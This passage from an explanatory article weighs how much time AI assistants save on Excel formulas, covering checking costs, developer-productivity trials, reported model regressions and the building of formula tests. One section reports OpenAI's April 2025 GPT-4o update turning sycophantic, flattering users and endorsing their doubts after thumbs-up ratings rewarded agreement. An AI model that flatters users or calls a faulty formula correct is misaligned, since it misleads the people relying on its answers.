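| Assistant, check catches every error | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Using the formula unchecked is by far the quickest choice for a rough total that nobody will rely on, but the slowest for a total that goes into a budget. If a check catches 60% of errors, spending three minutes on it saves time on average once a missed error would waste more than an hour. If the assistant were right 98% of the time, that threshold would rise to 260 minutes. People who check less as assistants improve are therefore not necessarily careless, although they will be less prepared for the errors that remain.

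The averages also don't show what using the assistant feels like. Nine times out of ten, a user who never checks gets a correct formula in one minute. The tenth formula takes up 200 minutes, perhaps a month later and perhaps of a colleague's time. Such a user could honestly report that the assistant saves a lot of time.

Whether the user keeps the formula matters a great deal for a weekly task. A SUMIFS formula that passes a careful check in January will keep adding up new sales as long as the layout stays the same and the ranges cover the new rows. Someone who asks the assistant for new totals each week spends the five minutes 52 times a year, more than four hours in all, and takes a new 10% risk each time. However, an error in a saved formula also stays, so L grows with every week that the error goes unnoticed.

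### Loud errors and missing entries

A less capable assistant can be more useful if its errors are easier to see. For example, one assistant might get 95% of formulas right but make only silent errors, while a weaker one gets 85% right but shows #NAME? or #REF! every time it fails. The times are the same as before, and a missed error wastes 200 minutes.

| Assistant | No check | Three-minute check that catches 60% of silent errors |
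|---|---|---|
| 95% right, silent errors | 11.0 | 8.3 |
| 85% right, loud errors | 2.5 | 5.5 |

The weaker assistant wins easily, and checking its work only wastes time. A benchmark would still put it ten points behind.

This holds only if the errors are obvious, and weak models' errors seldom are. About nine in ten of the wrong formulas from Xie's small model ran and gave a normal-looking result. With that mix of errors, the assistant that is right 85% of the time would lose the user 28 minutes per unchecked formula. A cheaper model is therefore worth using on jobs where the software or the user can spot its failures at a glance, but being less capable is not an advantage in itself.

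Users can make some silent errors loud themselves. In the sales workbook, a spare cell could hold

`=ROUND(SUM(G2:R5)-SUM(C2:C501),2)`

which compares the 48 totals with the sum of all the sales and should show 0. It exposes ranges that stop at row 401, and also the missing dollar signs that turn 44 totals into zeros. It even catches a region that appears in column B but not in the grid. It can't tell if the totals for North and South have changed places. Still, it takes half a minute to write and works again every time the data change, which makes it much cheaper than reading the formula each week.

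Omissions take longer to check for than wrong entries, because the user has to search everything the assistant left out. Suppose a user asks for all sales over $10,000 in a 500-row spreadsheet and gets a list of 20. Looking up each one takes perhaps ten seconds, or just over three minutes for the whole list. To find out whether any are missing, the user has to go through the other 480 rows, which takes 24 minutes at three seconds a row.

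A count is quicker when a formula can express the condition. If `=COUNTIF(C2:C501,">10000")` returns 23, the user knows within seconds that three sales are missing. Some conditions are harder to put into a formula, as with the three tenancies that Muse Spark 1.3 missed. A manager who checked the six it listed would have found nothing wrong with them.

### Do people catch the errors?

Everything above depends on d, the share of errors that a check catches, and there is some direct evidence on d for work produced by a language model. *COLDECO* (Ferdowsi, Williams and colleagues, 2023) presents an Excel add-in that helps people inspect a column calculated by generated code. In one example, the code fills a column with initials. The description says that it takes the first letter of the first, middle and last names, which sounds sensible. But two of the 11 people in the table have no middle name,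 so the calculation fails for them and leaves their cells empty. A user who reads the description and glances at the top few rows will approve the calculation.

The add-in describes the calculation in plain English, can split it into helper columns that show each intermediate result, and picks out one example row for each way the calculation behaves. In the column of initials, it would show one person with a middle name and one without.

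Twenty-four people used the tool on four tasks each, with at most seven minutes per task. All had written formulas before, and 18 were at least moderately experienced programmers. The generated column was correct in two of the tasks and wrong in a few rows in the other two. One of the faulty columns was supposed to mark popular or highly rated television shows, and the other was supposed to round book prices to end in 4, 5 or 9.

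| | Right diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty column of television shows | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Faulty column of book prices | 11 | 3 | 10 |

People correctly diagnosed the two correct columns in 43 of 48 cases, but the faulty ones in only 20 of 48. Excluding time-outs, they were right about the faulty columns in 20 of 32 cases, or 63%, close to the 60% Panko gives for ordinary spreadsheet inspection.

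The inspections weren't quick either, averaging about 4.7 minutes among those who finished the faulty tasks. If a check takes that long and catches only 20 errors in 48, and a missed error wastes 200 minutes, the formula from the start of this section comes to about 17.7 minutes with the assistant, compared with 17.8 by hand. The assistant then saves almost no time, even before counting the time people waste on correct formulas they mistakenly reject.

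That reading is pessimistic because the participants had to talk aloud as they worked, on somebody else's computer and with a tool they had just learned, and had only seven minutes, while a real user can take longer. Ferdowsi and colleagues attribute much of the poor result to the time limit and tentatively conclude that the tool lets people diagnose generated code correctly. But the study had no group without the tool, so it can't show how much the tool helped. Most of the participants could program, so an average spreadsheet user might do worse.

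Each participant had helper columns for two of the four tasks, and the columns made no clear difference to accuracy. On the television task, the group with helper columns did worse (two correct diagnoses out of 12, against seven without), although a gap of that size could be chance. That task's calculation was a chain of conditions with the fault in the last one, and people had to expand it four times to reach the fault. Yet participants rated the helper columns 4.5 out of 5 for showing intermediate values. People may like seeing the working even when it doesn't help them find the mistake.

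OpenAI has since withdrawn Codex, the model used for these columns, and current assistants make fewer mistakes. This changes p but does little to improve d, because the remaining errors are probably the ones that affect few rows and are hardest to see.

### What programmers' trials add

Researchers have timed programmers with and without assistants far more carefully than they have timed spreadsheet users. They have also looked at how much work remains after generated code passes its tests, which pass rates don't measure.

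In 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from large open-source projects. The agent passed the projects' own tests on 38% of them. None of the passing solutions that METR reviewed was ready to use, because of missing tests, poor formatting or weak code quality. METR estimated that fixing one would take a person 20 to 30 minutes, about a third of the time an experienced developer needed for the whole task. In the formula above, repair time therefore applies even to solutions that pass the tests.

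METR's March 2026 follow-up, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, reports what happened when four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written patches for three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the automatic tests. That figure is already adjusted for the maintainers' strictness with human work, since they accepted only 68% of the human patches that the projects had adopted. Somebody would have had to spend time on another round of work for the rejected patches. The agents may still have been able to write acceptable code, because they couldn't revise their work after a review, as a human contributor would.

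If an assistant fills in a spreadsheet's totals correctly but types them as numbers, whoever maintains the workbook still has to replace them with formulas.

In METR's best-known trial, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. Bastick (2025), in *Introducing Excel’s New COPILOT Function*, described the trial to accountants and attributed the lost time to rewriting prompts, checking and fine-tuning.

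The developers kept fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Someone who throws away 56% of the results and does those jobs by hand saves time only if asking and checking together take less than 44% of the manual time, which is 4.4 minutes for the 10-minute formula.

These developers used tools from early 2025, and later results don't support the slowdown as a general finding. METR began a second round in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers who had also taken part in the first round now needed about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% less. Both estimates were uncertain enough that there may have been no gain. They also probably understate the time saved, because between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI, presumably the ones where it helped most. METR decided to redesign the experiment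 because it was getting hard to find people willing to work without AI.

An earlier experiment on a small job found larger savings. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng and colleagues (2023) asked 95 programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript. Those with GitHub Copilot took 71 minutes on average and the others took 161, a saving of 56%. The task itself probably explains much of the difference from METR's first trial. The programmers started from nothing, so the assistant's code didn't have to fit into a large existing project, and automatic tests showed when they had finished, so checking took almost no effort.

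Writing a new script to rename files is more like writing the web server than changing a ten-year-old project, particularly if the user tries the script on a copy of the folder first. Writing a formula for the sales grid is also a small job, but without the control cell it has no automatic test. Fixing one lookup in a 15-sheet budget that several people have built over the years is closer to what the developers in METR's study were doing.

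The one comparison that involves Excel itself comes from Britain's Department for Business and Trade, which trialled Microsoft 365 Copilot with 1,000 licences in late 2024. Staff with Copilot were faster at summarising reports and writing emails, but in the tasks that evaluators observed, they took longer over an Excel analysis than staff without it, and their analysis was less accurate. In their diaries, staff had reported saving time on data analysis. Few people did the observed tasks, and Copilot's models have since changed, so this is weak evidence about the product in December 2026. The mismatch between reported and measured time is harder to dismiss, because METR found it too, among different people doing a different kind of work.

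### When checking means doing the job again

Excel's COPILOT function, which put a language model's reply directly into a cell, is an example of a tool whose output can take too much work to check. In August 2025, Bastick, writing for the accountants' institute ICAEW, gave it the first-year sales and growth rates of five products and asked for a five-year projection. The table looked impressive, but one cell showed 22,517 instead of 22,497, and every figure in the final year was wrong.

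An error of 20 in 22,497 is less than 0.1%, so nobody would spot it by looking. Users couldn't follow the working either, because the cell contained only the request. The only way to check the table was to recalculate it with ordinary formulas. The checking time c is then at least as long as doing the job by hand, so however accurate the assistant is, it saves time only if the user trusts it completely and skips the check. Bastick predicted that people would spend "all our time saved on building models checking them". The prediction fits this function well, but it is too pessimistic about an assistant that writes a SUMIFS formula, which the user can read.

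Results the user had already checked could change at the next recalculation unless the user pasted them back in as fixed values. The function could also leave out rows when it returned a long list, which is the kind of error that takes longest to find. Microsoft suggested asking for shorter lists as a workaround.

Bastick also asked the ordinary Copilot assistant how the new function worked. It got the syntax wrong, adding an argument that didn't exist, and told him there were no usage limits when the limit was 100 calculations every ten minutes. A user who believed it would soon have seen an error message, so the mistake would at least have wasted little time.

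Microsoft had planned a general launch for January 2027, according to TechRadar, before it decided on the September 2026 withdrawal.

### Copilot changes its models

Customers were also unhappy with the main product, the Copilot assistant that companies were paying for. In the summer of 2025 they complained that it was buggy and not good enough at automating work in Excel or PowerPoint, according to The Information's *How Microsoft’s New Office Chief Fixed Copilot and Won Over Nadella*. Satya Nadella seems to have been frustrated too. The Decoder reported that he complained in an internal channel that summer that Microsoft was taking too long to ship features for complex Excel work such as financial models.

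Charles Lamanna, then one of Microsoft's presidents and now head of Office and Copilot, proposed to Nadella that Microsoft pay Anthropic for its models. Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI, and Copilot had until then relied on OpenAI's models. Lamanna recalls that the idea was "heresy" at the time, according to an October 2026 newsletter by Michael Parekh. Copilot now routes each task to a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft.

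On Microsoft's earnings call of April 29, 2026, Nadella described the problem as solved. He was talking about Agent Mode, which creates and edits workbooks alongside the user and had just become the default for subscribers. APH Networks' *Microsoft Is All-In on Agentic AI and Vibe Coding*, citing CNET, quotes him as saying, "It sort of didn't work until it started working." He credited the change to the arrival of a good enough model.

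The chief executive's statement on the earnings call is easier to believe because he was conceding that his company had been selling something that didn't work, though he is not a neutral witness. Grumiaux reported a similar admission in December, that the models had not been good enough for complex work in Excel. Companies had been paying $30 a month for each licence since November 2023. To cover that, an employee who costs $40 an hour has to save 45 minutes a month, which takes nine formulas at the best-case saving of five minutes each. A heavy user of Excel can easily reach that number, but someone who writes two formulas a month would also need Copilot to save time elsewhere.

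In an essay published on December 6, 2026, Nadella addressed the opposite worry, that companies use more AI than a job needs. He argued that today's models are already capable enough for much everyday office work and that companies should ask "how much intelligence the task is worth". Constantin (2026), in *Satya Nadella’s two frontiers of intelligence essay turns to AI costs*, traces the idea to the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1961 that each further search for information brings a smaller return. One of Nadella's examples is a small, fast classifier that decides whether a request needs a large model.

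The essay is about the cost of running models, which for a single formula is usually far less than the user's time is worth. Stigler's argument applies at least as well to checking. Spending the first minute on a control total catches a good share of the likely errors. Rereading the formula for a tenth minute catches few more, and is worth it only for a workbook in which a mistake would be very expensive. At Microsoft's Ignite conference in November, Nadella asked how anyone can trust such powerful technology and answered "by definition, you can't", Constantin reported.

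Microsoft trained its own smaller model for Excel, which also runs on older and cheaper chips. Microsoft AI's *Hill-Climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* reports that, based on user feedback, the model matches GPT-5.6 in quality on the most common tasks. That is plausible, since those tasks are presumably easy and leave a larger model little room to do better. But the feedback leaves out any errors that users didn't notice.

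## How far can users' own reports be trusted?

A typical user report is a one-sentence forum post claiming that a model is better at Excel formulas than one ranked above it. The claim could easily be true, since general rankings are weak evidence of skill with formulas. But nobody else can check it, because the user leaves out the exact model and its settings, the request, the workbook, the number of attempts and how they judged which formulas were right.

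An honest user who tries only a few formulas can easily post the wrong ranking. Suppose one assistant gets 90% of formulas right and another gets 80%, and a user asks each for five. The better assistant gets more right only 49% of the time. They tie 34% of the time, and the weaker one does better the other 17%.

Some users provide much more detail. In *Adventures in AI*, Thackston describes asking Claude for a formula for a sheet of patient records. The table shows which of the missing details he supplies.

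| Detail | Why it matters | In Thackston's account |
|---|---|---|
| Model and settings | one product name can cover several versions and effort levels | "Claude", with no version |
| Request | vague wording leads to more varied answers | quoted in full |
| Workbook | blanks or numbers stored as text can break a correct-looking formula | described but not shared |
| Attempts | a few tries can mislead | one formula, which he tried "over and over" |
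| Judging | a quick look misses silent errors | whether the column filled with "Met" and "Not Met" |

Each record had a medical code in one of two columns, CPT or HCPCS, and never in both. Thackston wanted "Met" or "Not Met" depending on the code. Claude's formula looked up each column's code in a separate table, using two tests like this one, joined by OR inside an IF:

`VLOOKUP([@CPT],CriteriaTable_CPT,2,FALSE)=TRUE`

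If either test was true, the result would be "Met". Claude also told him to list only the qualifying codes in the two lookup tables. The formula never worked. He merged the two columns into one and simplified the formula, but that didn't help either. He eventually found that the non-qualifying codes had to be in the table too. He writes that he isn't entirely sure why the original failed.

Thackston's account contains enough detail to work out what went wrong. An exact VLOOKUP that finds nothing returns #N/A, and OR returns an error if any of its conditions is an error. One of the two columns is always blank, so one of the lookups always fails, and every record should show #N/A. Wrapping each comparison in IFNA, with FALSE as the fallback, would have fixed it. He had told Claude that only one column would ever be filled, so the fault was in the formula and not in an unclear request.

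This report is good evidence of one specific mistake, but it doesn't show how often Claude makes that mistake, whether a current version still does, or whether another model would have done better.

### Why complaints are hard to count

People have more reason to post about a failure than about a formula that worked. As a made-up example, suppose users post about one in ten failures. An assistant that handles 10,000 requests and fails on 5% of them gets 50 complaints, while another that handles 1,000 and fails on 10% gets ten. The more reliable assistant gets five times as many complaints because it handles more requests.

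Expectations also affect what people notice. Someone who has just read that a model is getting worse may blame its next wrong formula on the decline, even if it made similar mistakes a month ago. In the OpenAI forum thread *Codex is rapidly degrading*, about OpenAI's programming agent, one user replies "Me too" and another is glad not to be the only one. Others describe the program hanging, which is a different fault from writing worse code. A long thread like this shows that people are unhappy, but it contains few independent observations.

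Users also differ in skill and in what they ask for. One person may need a SUMIFS formula for a tidy table, and another may need to repair a 15-sheet budget, so they can recommend different assistants and both be right. Over time, a user who succeeds with small jobs moves on to harder ones and can then mistake the extra failures for a decline in the model.

Yet reports contain things that benchmarks often leave out, such as files with odd layouts, requests in people's own words, and failures that no test designer thought of. Thackston's records, for example, always had one column blank, and Claude's formula would have passed a test with both columns filled in.

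### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

By July 2023, users had been complaining for more than a month that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was getting stupider. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared its March and June versions in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* In the first release of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Futurism wrote that the study affirmed what users had been saying.

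Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that every number in that test was prime. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". A model that always answers "prime" would score 100% on the original test without doing any mathematics. They concluded that the two versions were equally bad at the task and differed only in their default guess.

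That conclusion probably goes a little too far. Chen and colleagues later used 500 primes and 500 composites, and accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. The June version labelled 98.7% of the numbers composite, so it did barely better than chance. If the March version still identified 97.6% of the primes, it must have got about 70% of the composites right. The two groups chose different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor removed all numbers with a factor below 30, while roughly four in five composites in the range that Chen and colleagues sampled are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The March version could apparently identify many of these easier composites.

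It did so mostly by writing out its steps, as instructed. Without that instruction, it scored only 59.6%. The June version didn't follow the instruction, and its replies averaged four characters, down from 638.

The coding result is simpler to explain, because a change in formatting accounted for the whole measured drop. Chen and colleagues gave both versions 50 easy programming problems and sent each reply straight to an automatic judge. The share that ran and passed fell from 52% in March to 10% in June because the June version had put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the judge from running it. With the extra text removed, 52% of the March answers and 70% of the June answers passed, so the code had, if anything, improved.

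Narayanan and Kapoor found no evidence that GPT-4 had lost capability, but they accepted that a change in behaviour can hurt users just as much. A person who copies a formula out of a chat window would hardly notice a few extra marks around it, but a script that puts the whole reply into cell G2 would stop working. Users were right that something had changed, but "stupider" described it poorly. Zou himself told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

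### The update that felt slightly off

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT, even though some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the automatic tests had generally looked good, and so had an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version.

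The rollout finished on April 25. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day. None of OpenAI's release tests had measured sycophancy.

The testers were right to worry about the update, and the tests had a gap. But several testers were worried about tone and style, and nobody had explicitly flagged the actual problem, sycophancy. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers have had a bad feeling about an update that turned out fine, so the case doesn't show how reliable such feelings are.

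Another kind of user opinion, the thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating, helped to cause the fault. The update had added these ratings to the training signals, and OpenAI believes that this weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. People tend to reward agreement, so an assistant that assures a user that a faulty formula is correct may well get a thumbs-up.

### Three bugs behind one set of complaints

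In late August 2025, developers were sharing examples of poor code from Claude on Reddit, X and YouTube, and some suspected that Anthropic was limiting the model to save money. Willison (2025) noted that such complaints are often unfounded, but these were not. By then, Anthropic had confirmed that a faulty software update had degraded Claude Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours.

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traced the wider complaints to three bugs in the systems that run the models. The company's evaluations hadn't captured the problems users described. One bug affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). About 30% of Claude Code users encountered that bug at least once.

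A benchmark can easily miss a fault that affects only some requests. Suppose a bug hits 1% of requests and halves their success rate, from 90% to 45%. The average score drops by 0.45 points, well below the 1.5-point standard error of a 400-task test. If the bug hits 16% of requests, the score drops by about seven points, but only while the fault is at its worst. Affected users get wrong answers about half the time while everyone else sees nothing unusual, so their reports contradict each other. Anthropic gives this as one reason it took so long to find the cause.

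Users were right that quality had fallen. Anthropic denies their explanation and says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Outsiders can't check that directly, but the bugs are enough to explain the kind of complaints users made.

### Many small faults in Codex

OpenAI had a less clear-cut case that autumn. Complaints about Codex increased around the launch of a new model on September 15, 2025, but the company's usage and main product figures showed no obvious problem. A team spent a week testing possible causes, and engineers went through more than 100 user reports a day. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that they found several small faults but no single large one.

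Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, so OpenAI removed it. Codex also became less accurate each time it summarised a long conversation to free up space, and more sessions were now long enough to need this. Another bug made replies switch language mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Users had also connected more external tools to Codex, and OpenAI's tests favoured simpler set-ups. Part of the decline users saw may therefore have come from how they were using Codex.

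The investigation also missed a regression that a user who posts as johnzfitch reported in January 2026 in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*. He traced it to a security step that ran whenever Codex started. By his account, the regression had been in every release since October 1, so it was already there when OpenAI published its findings on October 31. It can't explain the complaints from September, which came before the faulty release. Months of general complaints hadn't led to a fix, but johnzfitch supplied the cause, timings and instructions for reproducing the problem, and OpenAI had a fix the next day.

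### Claude Code in spring 2026

The best-documented complaint of 2026 came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip company AMD. She wrote on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults, that people could no longer trust Claude with complex engineering. Her evidence covered 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls from January to March, according to Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026).

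One of her explanations was a change that hid the model's reasoning from the user. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that the change affected only the display, not the reasoning itself. Nolan (2026) recounts in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that, for several weeks, Anthropic's statements implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame.

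In late April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* confirmed three faults, all in the software around the model.

| In force | What changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| March 4 to April 7 | default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | quicker but slightly weaker answers |
| March 26 to April 10 | a bug kept deleting earlier reasoning in sessions that had once been idle for over an hour | Claude became forgetful and repetitive |
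| April 16 to April 20 | a new instruction limited the length of replies | a 3% drop on one evaluation |

At first, neither Anthropic's tests nor use by its own staff reproduced the problems. The second fault had passed code reviews and automated tests, and an unrelated change hid it in most sessions, so finding the cause took more than a week. Anthropic says the fixes were possible because users sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples.

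So Laurenzo was right that the product had got worse, but at least partly wrong about why. Anthropic's list may not fully explain her data either, because its earliest change dates from March 4 and can't account for any decline in January or February.

Users can easily blame the model for problems that arise elsewhere, because its name is what they see. Vaughan (2026), in *Don’t Blame the LLM*, describes a July 2026 study by Ben Sghaier, Li, Adams and Hassan that followed coding agents over time and traced changes in quality to the software around the model. The same confusion could affect a report about Excel formulas. In March, two people could both have been using Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, one at high effort and the other at medium. Most users never changed the default effort level.

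A model can also change without a new name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

### Trackers that repeat a test every day

Public trackers are meant to settle such disputes. They run coding tasks every day and plot the share an agent completes. MarginLab's tracker runs 50 tasks a day from SWE-Bench-Pro, a test of real programming problems, in the same Claude Code program that customers use, so it would detect a change in either the model or the software around it.

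Fifty tasks are too few to show a small decline in one day. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* lists how much the pass rate must change before the site calls the difference statistically significant.

| Tasks | Time at 50 a day | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | one day | 13.8 points |
| 350 | one week | 4.8 points |
| 1,400 | four weeks | 2.3 points |

The first figure is the usual 95% margin for a pass rate of 55% on 50 tasks, which is 1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 / 50), or 13.8 points. If the 50 tasks are the same every day, this margin is probably too wide, because differences in difficulty between tasks then cancel out.

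Brown's *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days* reports that Claude Code's pass rate rose from about 54% with Claude Opus 4.6 to about 65% with Claude Opus 4.7 and stayed there for a month, which is good evidence of a real improvement. Codex stayed between 54% and 58% through three model versions. Brown also reports that Claude Code declined over the final week, but the only figure he gives is the last day's 52%. If that day had 50 tasks, a 13-point drop is right at the edge of the 95% margin of error, and about five days in 95 would fall outside that margin by chance alone. Brown advises readers not to trust a single bad day. He also sells access to competing models, so he benefits when customers worry that one of them is getting worse.

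A tracker of this size would have had mixed success with the faults of spring 2026. It could have detected the lower effort setting, which lasted almost five weeks, if the drop was more than two or three points. The instruction to keep replies short was in force for only four days. The tracker would have run 200 tasks in that time, enough to reveal a drop of about seven points but not the 3% drop Anthropic measured. The deleted reasoning would probably never have shown up, because it affected only sessions left idle for more than an hour, and an automatic test doesn't pause that long.

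## How can user reports be turned into a proper test?

User reports describe real work, but rarely in enough detail for anyone else to repeat it. A test fixes the request, the workbook and the right answer in advance, so every assistant gets the same task. Suppose someone reports that an assistant's formula for the sales grid "just shows zeros". Turning that complaint into a fair task takes several steps, and most of the possible mistakes come early, when testers choose the cases and decide what counts as correct.

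### Collect successes as well as failures

Calculating a failure rate requires knowing how many requests succeeded. The simplest way to find out is to have a group of users save all their formula requests for two weeks, whatever the outcome. Each record should include the request, the workbook, the reply, the date, and the product, model and effort setting.

Testers also have to check the replies that nobody complained about. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats that users shared in return for free access to ChatGPT. The model labelled 62,557 of them as failures. In 79% of those, the user gave no open sign that anything was wrong. Only 12% were plainly visible, and the rest were mixed.

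The 79% probably overstates how many users went away with a wrong answer. In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message, so no complaint about the answer could appear. Among longer conversations, the share of failures that were invisible fell to 50%. The most common label was "the walkaway", for conversations that ended abruptly, and some of those users may have had what they needed. But even at the lower rate, a collection of complaints would miss about half the failures.

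### Remove duplicates and private data

If ten people report the same missing dollar sign, the test needs only one task for it. The number of reports is still worth recording, because it helps show how common the problem is. *Ever-Improving Test Suite by Leveraging Large Language Models* (2025) applies this idea to ordinary software. Its tool sorts what happens in live use into cases that are already tested, not yet tested or prone to errors, and writes new tests only for the untested ones.

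Real workbooks contain names, salaries and customers' orders. Deleting the sensitive columns can leave copies in hidden sheets, comments and the stored data behind pivot tables, so it is safer to build a new workbook with invented data. The invented data should keep the oddities of the original, such as blank cells, stray spaces and numbers stored as text, because one of them may have broken the formula.

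### How SpreadsheetBench filtered forum posts

Forums already hold many user reports, and Ma and colleagues used four Excel sites to build SpreadsheetBench. They kept only solved, testable and representative problems about changing a spreadsheet, which excluded questions about buttons or input forms. Where a post had no "solved" tag, they used GPT-4 to look for signs of a solution, such as a thank-you note. Annotators dropped posts that were ambiguous, had too many replies or came without a workbook. They favoured posts with many views and kept both easy and hard ones.

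GPT-4 then condensed each thread into a single instruction, which annotators checked against the original. The annotators also specified the cells where the answer had to go, such as D2:D6, so that a right answer in an unexpected place wouldn't count as wrong.

Next, the annotators made two altered copies of almost every workbook. They aimed for awkward cases that occur in practice, such as an empty cell that should contain a zero. The copies made the test noticeably harder. On a sample of 50 questions, human experts got 71% of the workbooks right, but they got every workbook right for only 62% of the questions.

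Two of these choices have side effects. Keeping only solved posts leaves out the questions nobody on the forum could answer, which may include some that people most need help with. Annotators also used the forum's solution to produce the right answers for the altered copies. Ma and colleagues point out that some forum solutions work only on the workbook in the post. If annotators applied one of those to new data without noticing the problem, the reference answer would be wrong and a correct formula would be marked wrong.

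### Reproduce the case and cut it down

Testers should first paste the reported formula into the workbook and check whether it gives the result the user described. Excel will give the same result every time, so this settles whether the formula is wrong. The assistant, however, may not write the same formula again. If it makes the mistake in one attempt out of ten, there is a 59% chance that five new attempts will all avoid it. A case that now works should stay in the test as an ordinary task, because dropping every such case would leave mostly errors that the assistant makes consistently.

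The next job is to delete rows, columns and sheets for as long as the formula still goes wrong. For the sales grid, six sales are enough:

| Row | A: month | B: region | C: amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | North | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | East | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | North | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | East | 8 |
| 6 | 1 | East | 16 |
| 7 | 2 | North | 32 |

The grid has East in F2, North in F3, and months 1 and 2 in G1 and H1. The right totals are 18 in G2, 8 in H2, 1 in G3 and 36 in H3. Each sale is double the one before, so any wrong total shows which sales the formula counted. For example, a 4 in H3 means the formula missed the 32.

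The order of the rows matters too. If a formula has no dollar signs on its row numbers, copying it down to row 3 of the grid leaves out the sale in row 2. That sale belongs to North, so North's total comes out wrong. The mistake would go unnoticed if the sale belonged to East.

The full-size workbook is still worth keeping for assistants that read files, because size itself can cause failures. In Ma and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o scored 20.6% on workbooks with up to 50 rows and 11.5% on longer ones. Thackston's patient records would shrink even further than the sales data, to two records, each with a code in a different column.

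### Write down what counts as correct

The request for the sales grid could read: "Write a formula for G2 that I can copy across and down. It should total column C by region and month. I'll be adding new sales at the bottom."

The last sentence changes which formulas are right. Without it, ranges that end at the last sale are fine. With it, they are wrong, and the SUMIFS formula for the 500-row workbook, whose ranges end at row 501, would fail. An assistant could pass with whole columns instead:

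`=SUMIFS($C:$C,$B:$B,$F2,$A:$A,G$1)`

Testers should also decide in advance whether typed-in totals can pass, whether the assistant may change other cells, and how much rounding to allow. If they decide after seeing the replies, they may grade the assistant they like more leniently.

A language model shouldn't supply the right answers unless somebody checks them. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted faults in past changes to software, had language models write tests for each faulty version, and accepted the tests unread. For between 8.4% and 16.9% of the faults, the tests treated the faulty behaviour as correct, so they would later reject the corrected code. With six sales, two people can each work out the four totals by hand and compare results.

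### Change the data

A formula that is right for these six sales can still be wrong for next month's. Four altered copies of the workbook, with one change each, cover the likeliest problems:

- **Added sale:** row 8 holds a sale of 64 by East in month 1, so G2 should show 82.
- **Region with no sales:** F4 holds West, so G4 and H4 should show 0.
- **Text amount:** the 8 in C5 is stored as text, and H2 should still show 8.
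- **Text month:** the 2 in A4 is stored as text, and H3 should still show 36.

Testers can check whether the test works before giving it to any assistant by trying it on formulas they know are wrong. This is called mutation testing: programmers make small changes to a correct program and count how many of the altered versions, or mutants, the test detects. Abraham and Erwig's *Mutation Operators for Spreadsheets* lists such changes, based on mistakes reported in earlier research. They include shortening a range at either end, replacing a formula with its current result, and using SUM where AVERAGE belongs.

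The table applies some of these changes, and a few others, to the sales grid. For each formula it shows the first check that fails.

| Formula in G2 | First check that fails | Shows | Should show |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVERAGEIFS instead of SUMIFS | G2 alone | 9 | 18 |
| No dollar signs on the column letters | whole grid, H2 | 0 | 8 |
| No dollar signs on the row numbers | whole grid, G3 | 0 | 1 |
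| Ranges that end at row 6 | whole grid, H3 | 4 | 36 |
| Ranges that end at row 7 | added sale, G2 | 18 | 82 |
| Totals typed in as numbers | added sale, G2 | 18 | 82 |
| SUM and FILTER, with no value for an empty result | region with no sales, G4 | #CALC! | 0 |
| SUMIFS on whole columns | text amount, H2 | 0 | 8 |
| SUMPRODUCT, comparing months with `=` | text month, H3 | 32 | 36 |

A user who looks only at G2 catches one of the nine. Copying the formula across the grid exposes three more, and the altered data expose the other five. Even the AVERAGEIFS formula would have passed if the user had looked only at H2, because East made just one sale in month 2, so the average and the total are the same.

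Amounts and months need separate text variants, because Excel's functions treat text differently. SUMIFS skips an amount stored as text but matches a month stored as text. The SUMPRODUCT formula does the opposite, since multiplying turns "8" into a number but comparing "2" with 2 gives FALSE. This version passes every check:

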